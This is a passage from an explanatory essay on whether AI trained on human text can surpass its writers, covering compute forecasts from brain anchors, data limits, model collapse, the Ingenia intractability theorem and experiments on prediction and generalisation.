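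Tyler thinks the software comparison is misleading. An emulator for an old computer is worth writing because it is much simpler than the programs it runs. In a brain, much of the complexity is in the small-scale machinery an emulator would have to reproduce, and the program is not cleanly separate from the computer. Eth has a similar doubt about Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to combine automated scanning with laboratory experiments on neurons. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at synapses, and researchers may have to observe it in a living brain with probes that do not yet exist.

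The fly research of 2024 to 2026 gives the doubters some support, because the team at Janelia needed a guess about what a circuit was for as well as a map of its wiring. But a guess about one circuit is far from a general theory of how brains learn, and the order-of-arrival argument is a sensible guess about research that hasn't been done.

AI researchers had mostly lost interest in the race. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors picked whole brain emulation as a promising approach, while 46% of those who attended conferences on general AI did. Language models then came mainly from the first row of the table, although training, rather than a programmer, produces most of their behavior.

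### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

Someone who sees no need to copy the brain may still use it to estimate how much computing power intelligence takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looked at several ways to make the estimate.

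One way to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain is to count its signals. If the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, then the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible. Another way is to take the computation machines already use to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain.

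A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than that many FLOP a second. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive.

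Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at less than 10%. Both figures assume the right software, which might be very hard to create. Neither is an estimate of the minimum computing power needed, because the most efficient method need not resemble the brain's.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such figures in 2020 to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to *train* such a system with 2020 methods, and compared the task with several quantities from biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised the anchors in 2022.

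| Anchor | Median FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life, from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

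The other 10% allowed for all of these estimates being too low. "Short", "medium" and "long" refer to how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped, from seconds to years. The first row includes a large allowance for human engineering being less efficient than nature. Without it, the total would be only $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 32 years (about $10^9$ seconds). Cotra then projected how fast computing power and training methods would improve, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

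Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to forecast AI by comparing computers with the brain, because the two use resources too differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated in 1988 that the brain does $10^{13}$ operations a second and expected human-level AI by about 2010. Computers passed that speed by then, but human-level AI did not appear. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky saw no better reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of computation. He also expected researchers to keep looking for methods that needed less computation, so he thought an estimate based on the methods of 2020 was likely to be too high.

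The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He no longer found Cotra's date plausible, mainly because one input was too low. Cotra had expected "effective" computing power, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because training methods improved far faster than expected. Cotra had based the estimate of that improvement mostly on one study of image recognition and had called it the least researched part of the forecast.

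A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The largest training runs of 2020 used about $10^{23}$ FLOP. If transformative AI needs $10^{34}$, effective computing has to grow by a factor of $10^{11}$:

$$\frac{11}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 20 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{11}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

So the date moves from about 2040 to about 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2040, partly because the forecast was based on slowing growth in spending and hardware. Alexander reports that correcting the inputs of a 2023 update to Cotra's model gives 2030.

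Computing power has kept growing since. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly $10^{27}$ operations, compared with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4 in 2023. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the recent rate in Alexander's figures, matching Astra's training with 2020 methods would take about $7 \times 10^{29}$ operations. That is well above Cotra's anchor for one human life but below all the others.

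Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that progress would follow computing power, and Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than 2050. Yudkowsky had also expected a new method to upset Cotra's calculation, and Alexander thinks none has. This is debatable, because around 2024 developers found that AI models do much better if they can reason at length before answering. Cotra's forecast did not measure this. Her approach still worked better than Yudkowsky predicted, though nobody could have known in 2020 which of its six anchors, spanning thirteen orders of magnitude, to trust.

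### Whether machines succeed only at narrow tasks

For decades, critics could answer each AI success by pointing out how narrow it was. A program that beat everyone at chess couldn't read a contract or plan a holiday. The brain does all of these things, and perhaps only something with its design could.

General-purpose language models have largely removed this objection. A single model can write software, translate, explain a contract and prove theorems using the same parameters. Models can also complete longer tasks than before. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that models were about to reach day-long tasks, and they now often finish software tasks longer than that.

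They are still much better at working with text and code than at physical work, and no machine yet matches the whole range of human skills. But the old claim that a machine could not be general at all without the brain's design is no longer believable.

### Energy, learning and data

Language models still differ from brains in ways, such as energy use, that people sometimes take as signs of a missing ingredient. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. If a data centre gets $10^{12}$ operations from each joule, a round figure for recent hardware, training GPT-6 Astra took about 280 million kilowatt-hours, or 50,000 times as much. However, developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

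Running a model is a separate cost. At the same efficiency, a computer doing Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations a second would draw about one kilowatt, fifty times what a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 10 cents an hour. Even a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would cost only $20 an hour in electricity. These differences in efficiency affect how many machines people can afford to run.

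Learning after training is a more serious difference. A person's brain keeps changing as they work, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use what it reads during a task but loses it afterwards, unless it keeps notes or its developers train it again. This could limit a model on a project that takes years and depends on skill built up along the way. Alexander doubts that there are many projects like this, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks, and staff often leave before a long project ends. Even if lasting learning is essential, a machine wouldn't have to learn the way the brain does. The fly model, which cannot form memories, shows that copying a wiring diagram wouldn't supply the ability either.

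Models also need far more data than people do. Someone reading three or four words a second for sixteen hours a day would read about 2.4 billion words in 32 years. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because people also learn by seeing and touching things and inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped, but they clearly learn more from each sentence.

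A method that needs thousands of examples is only inefficient when there is enough data, but it may not work at all in fields where people have written little or where nobody knows the answer yet. Almost all the text also comes from human brains. A model that learns from it copies what brains have produced without copying how they work, so it doesn't require emulation but still depends on what people already know.

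## The case that human text sets a limit

If a language model gets all its knowledge from what people have written, it seems unlikely to end up knowing more than they do. Sceptics give four main reasons:

1. Training rewards a model for matching people, so it gains nothing by being right where they are wrong.
2. Processing a text cannot add information about the world that the text does not contain.
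3. People leave much of what they know out of their writing.
4. Human text is running out, and text written by models is a poor substitute.

An answer to one of these arguments may not answer the others. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists has added a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples would take impossibly long, no matter how good the examples were.

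### Imitating people's mistakes

The argument from imitation follows from the way pretraining calculates the loss. Let $Q$ be the probabilities with which people write each possible next token, and $P$ the model's probabilities. The model's average loss is

$$E_Q[-\ln P] = H(Q) + D(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The model cannot change the entropy $H(Q)$, which measures how unpredictable people are. The divergence $D(Q\|P)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly. In the earlier example of the Swiss capital, $H(Q)$ was 0.80, and the model that was closer to the truth had a loss about 0.60 higher than that because its probabilities differed from the writers'.

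Most of the writers in that example were right, so a low sampling temperature would give the correct answer. But a low temperature doesn't correct a mistake that most writers share. If 95% of the texts that mention a drug give the same wrong dose, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat that dose more reliably.

An experiment from the early days of ChatGPT shows how superficial imitation can be. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, trained smaller models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitators had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. On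 tests of factual knowledge, programming and mathematics, they had hardly improved, and some had got worse.

The imitators did improve on a factual test when their training examples closely resembled its questions, and starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations. The experiment is good evidence that a little imitation transfers style before knowledge. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because Qwen3's pretraining used 36 trillion tokens, 240,000 times as many as the largest training set in the experiment.

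A better reply to the argument is that predicting a source can take skills that the source never used. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight. A short program generated each sequence from a table giving the probability of every symbol after every other. The researchers showed a language model the sequence and only part of the table. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. The model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far, and it learned to do so about as well as is theoretically possible.

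So a model can learn skills that did not go into producing its data. Still, the experiment does not show that the model's answers will be better than the source's, because the model's estimates were at best as good as the table the program already had. A model may be able to work out the right dose of a drug and still predict the wrong one, because people write the wrong one. There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, a plain imitator cannot beat its best source. The argument from imitation is therefore fairly good for predicting what a base model will say by default, but poor for judging what it can learn.

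### Information that the text does not contain

The second argument relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $X$ the text people have written about it, and $Y$ a model trained on that text. The mutual information $I(W;X)$ is the amount by which reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$:

$$I(W;X) = H(W) - H(W \mid X)$$

The usual unit is the bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the text is the model's only contact with the world, then

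$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

This holds for every method of training, including ones nobody has invented yet.

For example, suppose a river was equally likely to have flooded or not in 1350, and a monk's chronicle is right about whether it did 90% of the time. The chronicle contains $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53$ bits of information about the flood. The table shows how much a model could know after reading one such chronicle or three.

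| What the model has to go on | Bits about the flood | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| One chronicle, misremembered 10% of the time | 0.32 | 82% |
| One chronicle, remembered perfectly | 0.53 | 90% |
| Three chronicles, two of them copied from the first | 0.53 | 90% |
| Three chronicles with independent mistakes | 0.86 | 97% |

The model in the last row has more information about the flood than any of the monks had. The inequality limits it to what the three chronicles contain together, which is more than any one contains. For a language model, the limit is likewise the whole written record, and no human expert has read more than a tiny part of that. The third row shows that this advantage disappears if the monks copied one another, because all three chronicles then contain the same mistakes.

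The inequality also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so anyone who reads it already has, in this sense, all the information about them. They still have to do arithmetic to find 89 and 97. If the two primes had 500 digits each, the arithmetic would be beyond any existing computer. The axioms of mathematics also determine every theorem, so a proof of an old conjecture contains no new information, though mathematicians may spend a century looking for it. The inequality therefore sets no useful limit on how good a machine could become at mathematics.

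*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with secret messages. A reader with unlimited computing power would learn as much from an encrypted message as from the original. Any real reader finds the decrypted version far more useful, so processing the message increases the information that reader can use.

There is a version of the inequality for individual pieces of data, which measures information by the length of computer programs. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves, running a program $f$ on some data $x$ can increase what $x$ reveals about something else, $y$, by no more than the length of $f$:

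$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f)$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and the formula leaves out a small constant. Finzi and colleagues point out that the formula gives an odd result for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any person. The measure counts a program's length but not its running time, and AlphaZero's skill came from running for a very long time.

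The amount of computation used to produce data does not determine how much there is to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The models saw the first state of a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Under one rule, the pattern was so simple that the models mastered it almost at once. Under a second, the result looked random and they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally short and take the same time to run.

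*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts this distinction, although its subtitle denies that self-improvement is near for present methods. The paper treats the inequality as a ceiling on the total information, but accepts that more computation can give better access to the information under that ceiling.

Human text does limit what can be learned about facts that the written record leaves open. If present theories allow an experiment to come out in several ways, reading cannot reveal the result, and somebody has to run it. This is a serious limit in medicine or particle physics, and it applies equally to human scientists who only read.

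### What people do not write down

Much of what people know is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A cyclist can't explain balancing well enough for a reader to ride from the explanation alone, and surgeons learn from practice how hard to pull on a stitch. Researchers also leave out most of their failures. A published proof omits the weeks spent on approaches that didn't work, so a model trained only on published proofs would get few examples of someone recognising a bad idea and dropping it.

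How much this matters depends on the field. Programmers and mathematicians do most of their work in symbols, and some of their failures are recorded, for instance in the change histories that programmers keep. A model can also produce its own failures by attempting problems, if a verifier shows which attempts failed. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, go further and think machines should learn mainly from their own experience. Text contains much less about physical skills, and no verifier for them is as easy to run as a proof checker.

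Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks that computers use to recognise images, makes the best-known argument from physical experience. LeCun left Meta to build systems of a different kind at a new company, AMI Labs, and regards large language models as a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In an interview reported at the end of November by a Chinese technology site, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun compared the text that trains a language model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

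$$\text{text: } 3\times10^{13} \text{ tokens} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 9\times10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

$$\text{sight: } 16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2\times10^{6} \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2\times10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The text used to train a large language model comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much, but a small child takes in as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and doesn't give a model a firm grasp of physics, cause and effect, or space.

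The arithmetic is right but gives the conclusion little support. A byte of video usually carries much less information than a byte of text, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before. Children born blind receive almost none of this data, and they still learn to talk and reason. And if the quantities are equal, the child's advantage must come from the kind of data or what the child does with it, rather than the amount.

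LeCun gave better evidence for that in Seoul in October. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he observed that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He accepts that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he thinks is because such work involves predictable sequences. Most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. He therefore wants to build "world models", which learn how the world behaves and can predict the results of their own actions.

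This is a reasonable case that text is not enough for driving or housework, but it is compatible with superhuman ability in mathematics, as LeCun's own exception suggests. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, notes that a large enough neural network could probably represent a world model. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he therefore takes the dispute to be about whether a network can learn one from a feasible amount of text. That is a question for experiments, and the present evidence does not justify answering "never". Developers can also add images, video and robot data, which would avoid LeCun's objection without disproving it.

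### Running out of text

Even if human text contains enough to learn from, there may not be much more of it. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the estimate for text quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They expected developers to be using all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

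LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens for nearly all public text is thus probably too low, and Qwen3 was already trained on more than that in 2025. But if the largest training sets doubled every year, they would use up the extra text quickly, growing from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in about three years.

The obvious remedy is to have models write more text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested a crude version of this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write an equally large set of new articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

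Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a language model, each only on text generated by the one before, and perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 (higher is worse). By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this "model collapse". When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training set, the models got only slightly worse.

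When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor. The chance that the word never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor has no example of it, so the successor and later models will probably never write it. The data processing inequality leads to the same result, because a model trained only on an earlier model's text can't recover information about the original that the earlier model lost.

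Shumailov's experiment threw away the old text each time, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in another paper from 2024, compared throwing the old data away with keeping it. In a simple statistical model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the error after $n$ generations exactly for one policy and put a limit on it for the other. Here $c$ is the error of the first generation:

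$$\text{replace the old data: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{keep it: at most } c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten generations the first error is $10c$, and the second is at most about $1.55c$. The second stays below about $1.64c$ however long the process continues. The same pattern appeared in small language models trained on children's stories. The models got steadily worse if each learned only from its predecessor's stories, but not if the new stories were added to the old ones. Keeping human text therefore prevents collapse, though it doesn't by itself make the models better than the first generation.

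This requires new text that is better than what the model usually writes. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) derives a condition from the data processing inequality. Text written by a model can help only if something outside the model has influenced it, such as a verifier, a reference work or a real environment. Random variation in the model's writing does not count, because it is unrelated to what is true. For example, if a model solves 60% of a set of equations correctly, training it on all its answers also teaches it its mistakes. A program can prevent this by substituting each answer back into the equation and discarding the failures, so that the next training set contains only correct answers.

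Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in two tasks, a matrix calculation and summarizing news articles. But good verifiers are much easier to build for equations than for history or literary criticism, so the shortage of human text will probably matter most in subjects where answers are hard to check.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

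Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no supply of data would be enough. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do in different situations. Dr. Ingenia has conditions no real engineer enjoys:

- The examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right distribution.
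- Any method of learning is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented.
- A program that behaves as people do exists and is small enough to store.
- The method may usually fail, and the AI it finds only has to beat random guessing by a small margin.

In symbols, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that people might show in situation $s$. Picking a behaviour at random succeeds with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. With at least a small probability $\delta(n)$, Dr. Ingenia must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

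$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the length of a situation's description. The margins $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$. According to the "Ingenia Theorem", this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. For situations as complicated as real ones, the time and the number of examples needed would be astronomical.

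The proof uses another problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every answer perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method of learning, it would solve this problem too:

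1. Give the examples to the learning method and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples, and repeat both steps several times.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, there isn't one.

That would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that near-future AI systems will be at best "decoys", which look human in casual tests but behave very differently from people in an enormous number of situations.

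The published objection is that the proof does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply that later appeared in the same journal, accepts that the proof works for a method that can learn from any distribution a fast program could generate. Some of those distributions, such as the output of a good encryption system, are hopeless to learn from. But Dr. Ingenia needs to learn only from human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess.

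If the proof were enough, it would also rule out things that computers already do. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and prove that computers cannot learn to recognise images, which they have done since 2012. One could even prove that they cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real learning methods succeed because their design suits the structure of the data, and a proof about every possible distribution leaves that structure out.

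Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is possible. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that no learning method suits that behaviour particularly well.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either it happened by incredible luck or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This is a fair reply to the broad claim by van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-like cognition is intractable. It is less relevant to their theorem, because evolution did not involve learning from examples of human behaviour.

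Language models are a more direct problem for van Rooij and colleagues, who hold that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard they set for Dr. Ingenia. A model guessing among 100,000 tokens would predict the next one correctly once in 100,000 tries, and real models do so far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that predicting text is only a small part of behaving like a person. But even a valid proof about behaving like a person would not rule out a machine that is better than people at mathematics and unlike them in most other ways.

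## The case that predicting human text can take a model past its writers

Human text includes things its writers didn't know until they saw them, such as the result of an experiment, the score of a match or the position of a planet. A model that has to predict these things has a harder problem than the person who recorded them, so learning to predict human text might give a model abilities that the writers lacked. The arguments for a limit don't account for this, because they are based on the idea that human text is a record of what its writers know.

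### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPTs are a series of language models from OpenAI.) Imitating human text only requires writing something a person might plausibly write, whereas predicting a text requires working out what its particular writer actually wrote.

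One of Yudkowsky's examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of apparently random characters. Computing a hash is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from a good hash. Suppose someone chooses random passwords of 20 lower-case letters, computes their hashes, and publishes a web page listing each hash followed by its password. A model predicting the page's text has to predict each password from its hash. There are $26^{20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{28}$, possible passwords. A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than treat them as equally likely, which gives a loss of $20 \ln 26 \approx 65$ per password. A model that could reverse it would have a loss of zero.

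This case weakens the argument from imitation because imitating the page perfectly would take superhuman ability. The hash determines the password, so a model that matched the page's probabilities exactly would give the password a probability of 1. To do that, it would have to break the hash function, which no person can do. No real model will match the page perfectly, and Yudkowsky says the same of a similar case in which the model has to factor large numbers. But the training goal still rewards improvement beyond the writer's own ability.

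More ordinary texts have the same feature. A scientist writing the results section of a paper has already run the experiment and only has to report the numbers, but a model that has read the introduction and methods has to predict them.

Even people's mistakes can take skill to predict. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so writes that 52 − 38 is 26. A teacher who has seen the child's earlier work can predict the 26 while knowing that the answer is 14. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who acts out a character's mistakes without being prone to them.

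Some readers of the essay objected to its claim that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. People also have tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as anticipating what they are about to see, so the comparison means little unless one says how well each task must be done. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended a narrower claim, that predicting the text perfectly takes more than human ability. This claim is true and is enough for the argument. Another reader raised a more serious difficulty by pointing out that a model's training task doesn't determine what the trained model is like.

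### Brahe's record of Mars

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to science in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the law behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that trains only on texts from before 1602 and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. The better the AI understood how planets move, the lower its loss would be, whether or not Brahe understood their motion.

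Kepler rejected a model made of circles because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), while the observations were accurate to about 2. If a model's errors follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and its predictions assume that same curve, then its average loss per observation is $\ln \sigma$ plus a constant. The reward for cutting $\sigma$ from 8 to 2 would be a loss lower by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per observation.

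That is a large gain on each observation but a tiny one overall. If the journal held 10,000 observations and the model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did, finding the ellipse would reduce the average loss by about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. Training might never find the law, because the model could reduce its loss far more by learning more common patterns. But a law as general as gravity would also help predict almanacs, tide tables and the flight of cannonballs, so the total gain would be larger than the gain from Brahe's journal alone.

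Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on human text is enough "in principle" to take a model past its writers. Writing in early 2025, they thought that language models had not quite got that far, though according to a later note, AI had begun to do new mathematics. They also cite AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that studied human games of Go and then beat the best players. AlphaGo is a doubtful example of what prediction can do by itself, because it also improved by playing against itself and searched many moves ahead during a game.

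### What models learned from orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran something close to the Brahe experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets orbiting many suns and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

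The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics by training it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its orbit. A model that already represented forces should have needed only a few examples to predict the rest correctly, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each group of solar systems.

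They found something similar with the board game Othello. They gave a trained model small sets of made-up yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the position of the pieces, and looked at how it extended them to other games. It tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. The legal moves are enough to predict what may come next, so training had done little to make the model track the rest of the position. Models that did better on such tests also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the full position.

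In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model started training with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, so its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud of points. Gravity depends on distance, and a model with a poor map of space can't work out distances. More data helped, but in a simpler version of the problem, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

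Liu and colleagues then gave the model plain numbers instead of tokens, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The model now learned to fit an ellipse to the positions it had seen and continue the curve, much as Kepler might have done. To get from Kepler to Newton, they had to let it see only the most recent positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

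$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Given a long record of positions, a model can fit an ellipse to them without calculating the pull. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so calculating the pull is the natural way to predict the third. Liu and colleagues found representations of Newtonian force inside the model when they restricted it to two positions.

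So this kind of network can find the law, but good predictions don't guarantee that it will. The ellipse and the force law predict the same orbit, so the loss doesn't favor the force law, which is the deeper of the two. Liu and colleagues got the force law by using what they already knew about its form. A language model has an advantage over the orbit model because its text covers many situations in which the same law applies. A rule that works only for orbits would not help it predict a passage about falling apples.

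### Facts that no document states

Language models can sometimes combine scattered statements into a conclusion that no single statement contains. In a 2024 experiment, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a city a code name and further trained language models on documents that each gave only its distance from another city. The documents might place it 344 kilometres from London, 878 from Berlin and 1,053 from Madrid. Afterwards the model could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country or food without writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models trained only on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. The models were less reliable when the hidden pattern was complicated, and smaller models did worse.

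A 2023 study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a surprising gap in this ability. They trained models on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Anyone who understood the first statement would know the answer to the second question. Training on text can therefore produce a conclusion that takes several documents to reach while missing one that follows from a single sentence. (If the sentence is in front of the model when it answers, the problem largely disappears.)

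### Predicting words and experimental results

People are not very good at predicting the next token in a text, which is the task models learn in pretraining. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same passages. A model with only 125 million parameters beat all but one of the players, and that player had made just 70 guesses. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which measured how well they could assign probabilities.

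The players were new to guessing tokens and might have improved with practice, but the gap was large. The small models that won could not hold a sensible conversation, so predicting ordinary text better than people clearly does not give a model general superhuman ability. Much of the advantage comes from knowing how common each word and phrase is.

Predicting research results is closer to something people care about. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this with BrainBench, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They took summaries of neuroscience papers from 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, the altered version might report that activity in a brain region fell when it had risen. The task was to pick the real summary. For a language model, they counted the version with the lower loss as its choice.

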